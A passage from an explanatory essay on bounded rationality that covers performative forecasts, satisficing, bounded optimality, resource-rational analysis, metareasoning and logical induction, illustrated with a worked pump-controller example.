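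Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a better scoring rule could remove this incentive. For yes-or-no questions, they found rules under which the report with the highest expected score is arbitrarily close to the resulting probability, provided there is a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the outcome. They proved that no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two possible answers. Stuart Armstrong has proposed instead scoring the system only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its forecast, so that it has nothing to gain from influencing readers. Its forecasts then describe what would happen if nobody saw them, which may not be what readers want to know.

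None of these remedies settles what a forecaster should report when several forecasts would each come true if announced. Suppose a bank will fail if and only if the public expects it to. If everyone believes the forecaster, it can predict either outcome and be right. The evidence doesn't favor either forecast, so the forecaster's goals, or some accident of how it works, determine which one it makes and therefore whether the bank survives.

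## What rationality requires when computing power is limited

The controller's pump has only two possible conditions, so a little arithmetic shows which action is best. Few real problems are that small. An agent can have all the information it needs and still be unable to work out in time what to conclude from it or which action is best.

### Why the ideal is out of reach

Suppose the controller manages a plant with 300 parts, each of which is either sound or faulty. The plant has 2³⁰⁰ possible conditions, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could conditionalize by going through them one at a time. Faster methods exploit the fact that most parts affect only a few others. These methods often work well, but no known method is efficient in every case. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating the right credence can be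 just as intractable.

Checking one's beliefs for consistency raises the same difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a person with 140 logically independent beliefs. There are 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of them, about 1.4 × 10⁴², and a computer far faster than any in existence would need 20 billion years to check them all. (The encyclopedia calls these combinations pairs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.)

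Planning is no easier. Chess has simple rules and no hidden information, but it allows about 10¹²⁰ different games, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022).

The world also changes while an agent thinks. An article on the website Edge gives the example of someone who sees a pedestrian in the path of a car. Pulling the pedestrian away is the best action at that moment, but not if the decision takes more than a few seconds. An agent that ignores the time it spends thinking can therefore choose an action that was best when it started thinking but no longer is.

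Even when there is no hurry, finding the right answer can take more effort than the answer is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Leonard Savage's worry about his own theory. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute that digit to comply with the theory, because the digit follows logically from what the person already knows. Savage thought this would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. He suspected that allowing for this cost within the theory would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

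### Satisficing and type II rationality

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people perform the calculations of expected utility theory in complex situations. He proposed that they instead set an aspiration level, the least they will accept, and examine options one at a time until one meets it. This strategy is called satisficing. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not, so the search usually ends.

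Simon's main example is the sale of a house. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seller has three days and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000. On the third day the seller has to take the offer, which is $15,000 on average. The best acceptance price on either earlier day is the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting, which is $15,000 on the second day and $16,250 on the first.

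| Seller's rule for the first two days | Expected sale price |
|---|---|
| Take any offer | $15,000 |
| Take any offer above $19,000 | $15,855 |
| Take any offer above $15,000 | $16,875 |
| Use the best acceptance price for each day | $16,953 |

Satisficing loses only $78 compared with the optimal rule if the aspiration level is sensible, but more than $1,000 if the level is too high. To find the best prices, the seller has to know how likely each offer is on every remaining day. Simon's seller doesn't know this, and instead starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts it.

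Satisficing can also save an enormous amount of calculation. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of eight moves by each player from the middle of a chess game. In two positions he tried, he looked only for a move leading to a clearly won position and had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, called the ordinary principle of maximizing expected utility type I rationality. He defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Suppose computing Savage's digit of π lowers utility by 5, and a guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right. For a prize worth 1, a type II agent guesses, since guessing has an expected utility of 0.1 and computing would lose 4. For a prize worth 100, it computes, since computing yields 95 and guessing has an expected utility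 of 10.

But an agent must also work out how much thought to give a decision, which itself takes thought. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could first consider how to make that decision, and before that, how to choose among ways of making it. Each further level is harder to solve and brings less benefit, but type II rationality gives no obvious place to stop.

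### Four standards for a chess program

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian distinguish four standards of rationality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* and illustrate several of them with chess. A single chess program playing under tournament time limits is enough to show how the four standards differ.

| Standard | What the program has to do | Whether a program can do it |
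|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Act at every instant so as to maximize expected utility | No, because finding the best move takes time |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually return the move that was best when it started thinking | Yes, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | For each move, carry out whichever calculations lead to the best choice in the time allowed | Seldom, because selecting the calculations also takes time |
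| Bounded optimality | Get the best expected results of any program that the same computer can run | Yes, at least one program does |

Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality as metalevel rationality, or choosing the right deliberation for each decision. They allow that Good may instead have meant the design of a whole agent, which would bring his idea close to bounded optimality.

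A calculatively rational program would be a hopeless player because its calculation ignores the clock. It would still be working through every continuation when its time ran out. Russell and Subramanian complain that much of artificial intelligence nevertheless started from such programs and then tried to speed them up. They suspect, but have not proved, that this is the wrong place to start.

### The best program a machine can run

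The formal definition of bounded optimality has three ingredients: a machine *M*, the set *L*_M of all programs that *M* can run, and a class of environments, each with a probability *p*(*E*). Let *U*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the utility of everything that happens when program *l* runs on *M* in environment *E*, including the effects of any delay. The program's value is

*V*(*l*, *M*) = Σ_E *p*(*E*) *U*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

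and a program is bounded-optimal if no other program in *L*_M has a higher value. The definition of perfect rationality looks similar, but it maximizes over every possible way of pairing inputs with actions, including those that *M* is too slow to carry out.

Russell (2017) points out in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best. There may be a great many to compare, since a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

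Russell and Subramanian give an example in which the best program is easy to find. An agent has three decision routines. The quick one takes 2 seconds and produces an action worth 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and produces one worth 0.5, and the thorough one takes 7 seconds and produces one worth 0.7. A deadline will arrive at some moment in the next 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely. When it does, the agent takes the best action it has found, and gets nothing if it has found none. The last column shows what happens if the machine runs twice as fast.

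| Program | Expected value | Expected value at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Thorough only | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Quick, then thorough | 0.21 | 0.46 |

No other sequence of the routines does better on either machine. The thorough routine is a mistake on the slow machine because it meets the deadline only 30% of the time, but it is part of the best program on the fast one. What is rational for an agent therefore depends on its hardware as well as its beliefs and goals.

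Judging programs instead of actions also changes what counts as an error. If the deadline happens to arrive after 9 seconds, an agent that ran only the medium routine has a worse action than the thorough routine would have found. But the agent has made no mistake, because no program for that machine does better on average. The agent also avoids the regress of deciding how to think each time, because its designer has already handled the hard problem of choosing the program.

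Limits on agents' computing power can change which strategies are rational in a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play exactly 100 rounds, each should defect in the last, since nothing comes after it. Then neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Abraham Neyman showed that near-complete cooperation can be stable if the players are simple machines with few enough internal states for the number of rounds. One reason is that a player with too little memory to count the rounds cannot plan to defect in the last one.

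### The asymptotic version

Russell and Subramanian also tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. Existing sorters used a single neural network. At six letters a minute, an optimized sequence of networks, from fast ones to slower, more accurate ones, did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

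Such exact results are hard to obtain for richer programs. A trivial change to the machine, such as a faster way of multiplying by two, can alter which program is best, so a proof for one computer may not apply to the next. Computer scientists avoid this difficulty in measuring the speed of algorithms by ignoring constant factors, and Russell and Subramanian do the same. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

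*V*\*(*l*, *kM*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*) for every other program *l*′.

Here *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster, and *V*\* is a program's value in the worst environment of a given complexity. Such a program may not be the best for its present machine, but if that machine were faster by a fixed factor, the program would do at least as well as the best one does now.

This looser standard makes it possible to build one program for deadlines of any length. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then those for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best result so far. For any deadline *t*, one of these procedures is designed for a deadline of at least *t* but less than 2*t*. Because the deadlines double, running that procedure and all the earlier ones takes less than 4*t*. On a machine four times as fast, the program therefore always has an answer at least as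 good as the one a procedure designed for that exact deadline would produce on the original machine. This guarantee may be useful to a designer who can buy a faster computer cheaply, but it does not help an agent that cannot change its hardware.

### Resource-rational analysis of human thought

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. For a given brain and environment, they define the best strategy, or heuristic, for a decision as

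*h*\* = argmax_{*h* ∈ *H*} { E[*u*(result) | *h*] − E[cost | *h*] }.

*H* is the set of strategies that the brain can carry out. The first term is the expected utility of the judgement or choice that a strategy produces. The second is the expected loss of utility from using the strategy, which depends on how long it takes, how much attention and memory it occupies, and what else the person could have done with these resources.

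This approach can explain the bias called anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. The participants then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65, although the number on the wheel was obviously unrelated to the answer.

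Suppose that people start from the anchor and adjust in steps, each of which removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the estimate they would reach with unlimited thought. If the penalty is 1 for each percentage point of error and 2 for each step, another step is worthwhile only while the remaining distance is more than 10 points. If unlimited thought would lead to an estimate of 35%, a person who starts at 10% takes five steps and stops at about 27%, while one who starts at 65% takes five steps and stops at about 45%. In this invented example, stopping when another step is no longer worthwhile leaves each estimate biased towards its anchor.

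If this explanation is right, people should adjust further when the penalty for error is larger and less far when the penalty for taking time is larger. Tversky and Kahneman had found that paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect, but in 2018 Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman varied the two penalties separately in a new estimation task, and adjustment changed in the predicted directions. This is much better evidence for the theory than its fit to the original result, which almost any theory of incomplete adjustment could match. The theory still does not explain why people start from a number they know is random.

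### Charging for information

Economists have developed a different way to include mental limits. In Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, an agent can learn anything about its situation but pays for the amount of information it processes. It chooses what to attend to and how to act so as to maximize

E[*u*] − *κ* × (information processed),

where *κ* is the price of a unit of information. The measure of information is the same expected gain that appears in active inference.

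Suppose the pump's controller has no fixed sensor but can inspect the pump as closely as it likes, at a price of 10 per unit of information. Under the best inspection plan, it stops the pump 14% of the time. The pump is faulty in about 64% of the cases where the controller stops it and about 1% of the cases where the controller lets it run. The controller inspects mainly to avoid the more expensive mistake, running a faulty pump, and accepts many false alarms. If the price rises above about 33, the controller should always run the pump without inspecting it.

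The theory can explain why consumers fail to spend less as their bank balance falls, even though they could check it for free. But it treats all information as equally hard to process, whereas people tend to follow a few variables and ignore the rest. To capture this, the economist Xavier Gabaix proposed a model in which an agent attends only to the variables that matter most to its choice and assumes default values for the others.

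Measuring only the information an agent processes also leaves out much of the work of thinking. By Sims's measure, a distant digit of π contains no information, because it could not have been different. An agent limited only in how much information it could process would therefore know every digit without any work. Resource-rational analysis can account for the work of calculating the digits, because the resources it measures depend on the operations that a strategy uses.

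### Fast-and-frugal heuristics

Both approaches treat simple strategies as giving up some accuracy to save effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule can be *more* accurate than a complicated one, even if computation takes no effort. They study "fast-and-frugal" heuristics, which use only a few pieces of information and very little calculation.

In a famous early example, the psychologist Robyn Dawes predicted whether couples were happily married by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. Of 30 happy couples, only two fought more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Dawes's rule gives both factors equal weight, whereas linear regression would estimate the best weight for each from the data. In small samples, rules with equal weights often predict new cases better than regression does, because the estimated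 weights partly reflect chance features of the sample.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, which implies that free information never hurts an agent that conditionalizes with coherent credences over all the possibilities. Ignoring some information can improve a method that falls short of this standard, such as regression on a small sample.

Artinger and colleagues argue that the case for satisficing depends on the kind of problem an agent faces. When the agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, and can do the calculation, satisficing usually does worse than optimizing. When it cannot do the calculation or cannot foresee everything that might happen, there may be no optimum to find, and a simple rule can do better than an elaborate one. They note that Savage himself thought expected utility theory unsuitable for planning a picnic, because so many unforeseen things could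 happen.

Researchers in this tradition call a strategy ecologically rational if it suits its environment. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether a way of thinking is rational without saying where the agent will use it. Bounded optimality has the same consequence, since its definition includes a class of environments. The two approaches differ mainly in method. Gigerenzer's school identifies the rules that people use and tests them against rivals on new data, while Lieder and Griffiths derive a rule from assumptions about the mind and the task. Lieder and Griffiths say that researchers have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use. A derivation can narrow the choice, but it needs probabilities and costs that may be unknown in the very situations where Gigerenzer thinks heuristics do best.

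### Whether suitable costs could justify anything

Any failure to think is easy to excuse if thinking carries a penalty. A single reading of the pump sensor is worth 1.4 to the controller, so never looking at it is optimal if the penalty for each reading is 1.5. An observer who infers the penalty from the controller's behaviour will never find the controller irrational.

A theorist has similar freedom in deciding which strategies count as available. Suppose that one lever pays off 70% of the time and another 30%. Many people match these rates, pulling the first lever about 70% of the time. This wins 58% of the time, although always pulling the first lever would win 70%. Edward Vul and colleagues suggested that people might make such choices by running a few quick mental simulations. Someone who simulates one outcome and picks the lever that wins in it will pull the first lever 70% of the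 time. Taking the majority of three simulations raises the winning rate to only 61%, so one simulation brings more wins per minute unless pulling the lever takes over 33 times as long as a simulation. But always pulling the first lever needs no simulation and wins more often, so this argument justifies matching only if that strategy is unavailable.

Researchers should settle the costs and strategies before looking at the behaviour, preferably by measuring them separately, and then test the theory's predictions about new situations. The experiments on anchoring did part of this by controlling the penalties for slow and inaccurate answers. The theory can fail such tests. In some perceptual tasks, people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, and their pay depends on both speed and accuracy. Researchers have calculated when a person should stop watching to earn the most per second, and people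 tend to watch for longer than that.

Lieder and Griffiths allow researchers to revise their assumptions about the mind when predictions fail, which brings back some of the danger. They present resource rationality as a method for studying how people think, not as a new standard for judging them, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. A model's good fit to behavior after several revisions is therefore weak evidence that a person thinks well.

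### Whether anyone can find the best program

Bounded optimality requires only what an agent's machine can do, but the best program may be just as hard to find as the best action. Russell and Subramanian, for example, had not identified the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer.

One reply is that the search only has to happen once, outside the agent. A designer can spend months on a program that will make millions of decisions in seconds. Lieder and Griffiths say similarly that in people, most of the search has already happened through evolution, childhood and experience. A shopper can use a habit that has worked before instead of solving Lieder and Griffiths' equation.

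A designer can also approach the best program without identifying it. Russell and Subramanian consider a designer who learns the routines and estimates their quality from experience. If each learned routine is within *ε* of the best of its kind, and each estimate of quality is within *δ* of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most *ε* + 2*δ*.

These replies show that searching can be worthwhile, but not that it will reach the optimum. Designers have limited time too, and evolution may have adapted people to conditions that no longer exist. Lieder and Griffiths accept this and propose the weaker standard of using the strategy that does best given the available information about the environment. They add that even a resource-rational mind may need heuristics for choosing heuristics. Simon was more sceptical of the approach because agents generally do not know what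 resources further search would use.

Bounded optimality is therefore more useful for comparing programs than for finding an optimal one. If an engineer finds that one program does better than another on the same machine and in the same environments, she knows that the second is not optimal, even if she doesn't know which program is.

### Whether limits change the norm or excuse breaches of it

Philosophers disagree about how these limits affect what rationality requires. Some hold that the ideal applies to everyone and that limited agents merely have an excuse for falling short. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this view to physics, where a model without friction still shows how force and mass are related. On this view, an adult who checks many beliefs for contradictions is more rational than a child who checks few, though neither could check them all.

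An ideal can also be correct without being good advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody would teach children to add by giving them the axioms of arithmetic, though the axioms determine which sums are right. But imitating the ideal can make an agent perform worse. On the slow machine with three routines, the thorough routine comes closest to the ideal choice but has a lower expected value than the medium one.

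Thorstad's main example is a traveller who looks for a hotel room under $150 and within five miles of a conference. She rejects an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away and later books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Satisficing was a sensible way to choose, but she would probably change her mind if someone put the two rooms side by side. Philosophers have given three main accounts of such cases:

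- Simon held that behaviour is rational in the relevant sense when it results from appropriate deliberation, so booking the room was rational.
- Michael Slote held that an action can be right if it is good enough, even when a better one is available.
- Thorstad judges the booking and the method separately, each by whether it was the best available. The method was rational and the booking was not.

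One of Slote's own examples is a problem for his view. A woman sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could get more with no extra delay, risk or effort. Thorstad objects that she is turning down free money, which she could at least give to charity. Simon's view has a problem with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. It may be sensible to trust quick answers to small questions, since checking every one would take too much effort. But people who see their mistake withdraw the answer rather than defend it as the product of a good policy.

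Separating the two judgements fits both cases and also helps in judging blame. Thorstad describes a mother who is so occupied with feeding her children and keeping the lights on that she takes out a loan she cannot repay, and the family loses its home. She allocated her attention as well as she could, but she should not have taken the loan. Someone deciding whether she deserves help may reasonably care more about how she allocated her attention than about the loan.

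Savage's bet is harder to reconcile with Thorstad's view. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.1 in each possible value of a distant digit of π and bets on 7, but the digit is 4. The rules of probability require her to be certain that it is 4, so by the ideal standard both her belief and her bet are irrational. Yet unlike the traveller, who had seen both rooms and needed only a moment to compare them, she could not have done better without more thought than the improvement was worth. Calling her irrational but excused adds nothing to the observation that she did not know the digit. In her case, it makes more sense to say that limited computing power changes what rationality requires.

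## How an agent decides when to stop thinking

An agent that asks whether a distant digit of π is worth computing treats thinking as an action it can take or decline, weighing the expected benefit against the time and computation it uses. Computer scientists use the word "metareasoning" for reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act.

### The value of a computation

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson applied the theory of the value of information to computations and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea into a theory of whole sequences of computations and tried it in a program that plays the board game Othello.

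The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's final choice, minus the cost of the time the computation takes. For a single computation *c*, followed immediately by action, it is

E[maxₐ EU(*a* | result of *c*)] − maxₐ EU(*a*) − cost(*c*).

The value of a computation is the same as the value of information, except that the agent works out the result from what it already has instead of getting it from outside, as it does with a sensor reading.

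Suppose the pump's controller has stored a week of vibration measurements. A full analysis would settle whether the pump is faulty, but it would delay other work, a loss of 2. Once the controller knows the pump's condition, it makes no mistake, so the analysis is worth the loss it would otherwise expect from a mistake.

| | Best action without the analysis | Expected loss avoided | Value after subtracting the cost |
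|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Stop | 6.92 | 4.92 |
| No alarm | Run | 1.08 | −0.92 |

The controller should therefore run the analysis only after an alarm. It should always run the analysis if the cost is below 1.08, and never if the cost is above 6.92. But a fixed cost is a simplification. If the pump kept running during the analysis, a faulty pump would do more damage every minute, so the delay would do more harm after an alarm than after silence.

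### Looking one step ahead

Thinking usually comes in smaller pieces, and the value of one piece depends on what the agent would go on to compute after each possible result. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition, in which the agent continues in the best possible way after the first computation and pays for everything it runs. Working this out exactly is seldom practical. Russell and Wefald's approximation assumes that the agent will perform at most one more computation before it acts:

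1. Find the action with the highest expected utility at present.
2. For each available computation, estimate the expected utility of the best action once the result is in. Subtract the expected utility of the present best action and the cost of the computation.
3. If any of these values is above 0, run the computation with the highest value, update the estimates and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, stop and take the best action.

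An agent that follows this rule can stop too early, because changing its mind may take more than one result. Suppose the controller can run quick checks instead of the full analysis, and each check adds 0.1 to its loss. Like the sensor, each check flags 80% of faulty pumps and 20% of sound ones, and the errors are independent. After the sensor stays silent, the controller's credence in a fault is 1/37. One flag would raise it only to 0.1, still below the decision threshold of 0.2, so the controller would run the pump whatever the check showed. The rule therefore gives the check a value of −0.1, and the controller stops thinking. But two flags would raise the credence to 4/13, and the controller would then stop the pump. Running one check, and a second only if the first raises a flag, reduces the expected loss from the pump decision by 0.30, while the checks themselves add an expected 0.12.

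Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule calls for another computation, the best possible plan also continues, so the rule may stop too early but never too late. The rule is right to stop if it would also stop in every situation that further computation could lead to.

They also prove that, under the best plan, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. After silence, perfect information is worth 1.08 to the controller, so if every computation costs 2, the expected number is at most 0.54. Any plan that involves thinking includes at least one computation, which exceeds this limit, so the controller should act at once, whatever computations are available.

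The limit applies to the average, and a particular run can go far beyond it. Suppose one action is known to succeed half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second action, but each trial reduces its utility by 0.005. Knowing the action's true success rate would be worth 0.083, or about 17 trials. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the rate is two thirds, and each failure halves them, so a success and a failure return the agent to its original beliefs. It can't recover the utility it has already lost, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again. There is a small chance that the results will keep cancelling out until the agent, acting rationally, has lost more utility by simulating than knowing the success rate was worth.

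The value of one action can affect which computation an agent should run first, even when none of the computations is about that action. In an example from the same paper, a risky action is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, a steady one is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and a fallback has a known value. The agent can find out what either uncertain action is worth, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. If the fallback is worth 0, the agent should examine the risky action first, because the steady one would still be at least as good as the others even if it turned out to be worth only 0.25. If the fallback is worth 1, the agent should examine the steady action first, because the fallback would be the better choice if the steady action turned out to be worth 0.25.

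Exploration rules such as UCB1 cannot reproduce this switch, because they score each action by its own record and the number of trials so far. They are meant for real trials, where a poor action brings a poor result. A simulated trial takes the same time whether the action is good or bad, so UCB1 avoids unpromising actions more than it should. It also has no rule for when to stop. Hay and colleagues devised rules based on the value of computation that did better than UCB1 on standard selection problems and in the game of Go.

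### Deciding how long to decide

The controller must calculate the value of the analysis, 6.92 or 1.08, before it can compare that value with the cost, and this calculation also takes time. Whether the calculation is worthwhile depends on what the controller would do without it.

| Policy | Average cost per pump, including any analysis |
|---|---|
| Never run the analysis | 2.60 |
| Always run the analysis | 2.00 |
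| Run it only after an alarm | 1.32 |

Analysing pumps selectively saves 0.68 per pump compared with always running the analysis. If deciding which pumps to analyse cost more than that per pump, the controller would do better to analyse them all. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues more generally that perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none in many settings, since a good reasoner would reach the same answer with less computation. Some metareasoning can still do better than either perfect metareasoning or none.

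If the controller must also calculate whether to calculate, it faces the same regress as Thorstad's retirement saver, with a new decision about how to decide at every level. Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that people do stop at some level, and the problem is to explain what makes it rational to stop there.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the most ambitious answer. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or an amount that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime, so its options include testing the number on a computer. It may also be unsure whether its computer can run the test, so its options include buying a book of algorithms, and so on. Lipman repeatedly adds the ways of resolving the remaining uncertainty to the list of options, and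 proves that the list eventually stops growing, though this may take more than an ordinary infinite sequence of steps. The final list contains every way of thinking about the problem, including ways of thinking about how to think. The agent then picks the option that looks best to it.

Thorstad objects that problems with infinitely many layers have little to do with the problems limited agents face. Lipman's partial reply is that the economist, not the agent, goes through the sequence. The theorem shows that a theory can, without contradiction, describe a limited agent as choosing its best option. It helps the agent much less, because an option can look best to someone whose view of the problem is badly mistaken.

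Another answer, which Thorstad attributes to Philippe Mongin, is that above some level the recommendations may all lead to the same action. If every sensible way of deciding whether to analyse the pump after an alarm leads to analysing it, the controller loses nothing by skipping the higher levels. This answer works only where the levels agree.

The most practical answer, which Lieder and Griffiths gave for heuristics, is that most of the choosing happens in advance. The pump controller's designer, for instance, can work out the table above once and build in the rule "analyse after an alarm". The stakes also limit how many levels can be worthwhile. All the controller's thinking after an alarm, across every level, is worth at most 6.92. If each level takes at least 0.5 from that value, going beyond the thirteenth can never be worthwhile.

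Whether a built-in stopping rule solves the problem depends on whether an agent must know why it is rational to stop. If it must, the rule only moves the question to why the agent should trust the rule. But no agent, limited or not, could act if it had to justify every step first. It seems enough that the rule works well and that the agent would abandon it if it found that it didn't.

### Uncertainty about what follows from one's beliefs

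A deeper difficulty is that the controller calculated 6.92 using a credence of 4/13 in a fault, although it already had measurements that determine whether there is one. To put a value on a computation, an agent has to be uncertain of a result that already follows from what it knows, and the rules of probability forbid this.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows why with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the truths of arithmetic, and in particular "1 + 1 = 2" entails it. A coherent agent is at least as sure of what a claim entails as of the claim itself, so it must be at least as sure about the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, if the controller's measurements entail that the pump is faulty, a coherent controller with those measurements is already certain of the fault. It can learn nothing from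 the analysis, so the analysis has a value of 0, and by this standard no computation is ever worth running.

Good called estimates that change through thought alone "dynamic probabilities". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Russell and Wefald's conclusion that such estimates cannot obey the standard axioms, and criticizes many later theories for still using ordinary probability for the outputs of unfinished computations. Hay and colleagues use ordinary probability this way, treating the result of a computation as a random quantity like a sensor reading. Lipman makes explicit what this involves by following the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in allowing "impossible possible worlds", situations that contain a contradiction the agent has not noticed. On this view, thinking rules out impossible situations just as observation rules out possible ones.

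This works well enough when the agent has a track record. Of the pumps that set off the alarm, 4 in 13 are faulty, so 4/13 is a sensible credence for a controller that has not analysed its measurements. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested relaxing the rule about entailment until the agent has proved the entailment. But this doesn't settle what credence to have before the proof, which the agent needs in order to decide whether to look for one.

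The Dutch book argument cannot fill the gap. A bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the agent doesn't can guarantee a profit, so an agent that no bookmaker could exploit would have to know every logical truth. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but limit the bookmakers.

### Credences as market prices

"Logical Induction" describes a market with a share for every sentence in some mathematical language. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the agent's credence in the sentence. Each day a slow process of deduction proves more theorems, the agent sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if, across all outcomes consistent with the theorems proved so far, its possible gains grow without limit but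 its possible losses do not. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices.

One simple trader compares the price of a claim with the price of its double negation ("it is not the case that the claim is false"), which is true in exactly the same circumstances. If the prices are $0.50 and $0.70, the trader buys 0.2 of a share in the cheaper one and sells 0.2 of a share in the more expensive one. The payouts cancel, leaving a profit of 0.2 × $0.20 = $0.04 a day. If the gap stayed the same forever, these profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually close the gap. But if the gap lasted a thousand days, the trader would make only $40, which the definition of a logical inductor allows.

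A trader's orders must also change smoothly with the prices. Otherwise a sentence such as "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy it at 49 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50, when it is false. If orders change smoothly, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to construct a working algorithm, which each day combines a growing list of traders into one and finds prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing.

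Many other properties follow from the definition. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to assign a credence of about 0.1 to any such digit being a 7. It learns to assign high credences to provable claims long before the deductive process reaches them, if the claims follow an easily computed pattern. In the limit, its credences obey the rules of probability. It also comes to trust its future credences more than its present ones, as Good's theorem requires of an agent.

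With a credence of 0.1 in each digit, the agent can weigh the effort of computing Savage's digit against the prize, as type II rationality requires. But a logical inductor need not have reached this credence by the time someone offers the bet. The definition allows its prices to be arbitrarily bad on any finite number of days, and the known bounds on how quickly it learns are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing what to think about. They have shown that an agent can be reasonably uncertain about logic without contradiction, which Savage doubted, but an agent with ten seconds left cannot use their algorithm to decide what to do with that time.

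### Learning which choices pay

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to choices. An agent faces an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. In one decision, it can take a certain reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to a very distant binary digit of π. Under ordinary decision theory, it should compute the digit and choose accordingly. If it can't compute the digit, taking the 0.6 seems rational.

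Their agent makes a choice each time and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward. To count as rational, the agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and the rewards in those tests must fall further and further short of the promises.

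Suppose the certain reward *x* varies from one decision to the next. One hypothesis always recommends taking *x* and promises *x*. The agent always receives the promised reward when it follows this hypothesis, so it has no grounds for rejecting it and must eventually estimate at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Distant digits average 0.5, so tests of this hypothesis yield more than 0.49 on average, and the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore reach the larger of *x* and 0.5, and by the first condition its rewards must match them. If the agent cannot predict the digits, it can achieve this only by choosing the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and taking *x* when *x* is above 0.5.

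Such an agent can be built around an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, and no hypothesis can bid more than it has. One that promises 0.9 for the digit receives only 0.5 on average, so it loses 0.4 on average each time it wins and soon runs out of money. A small allowance lets it try again from time to time, in case its promises have become accurate. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no agent can meet the standard within the same time limit as all of its hypotheses.

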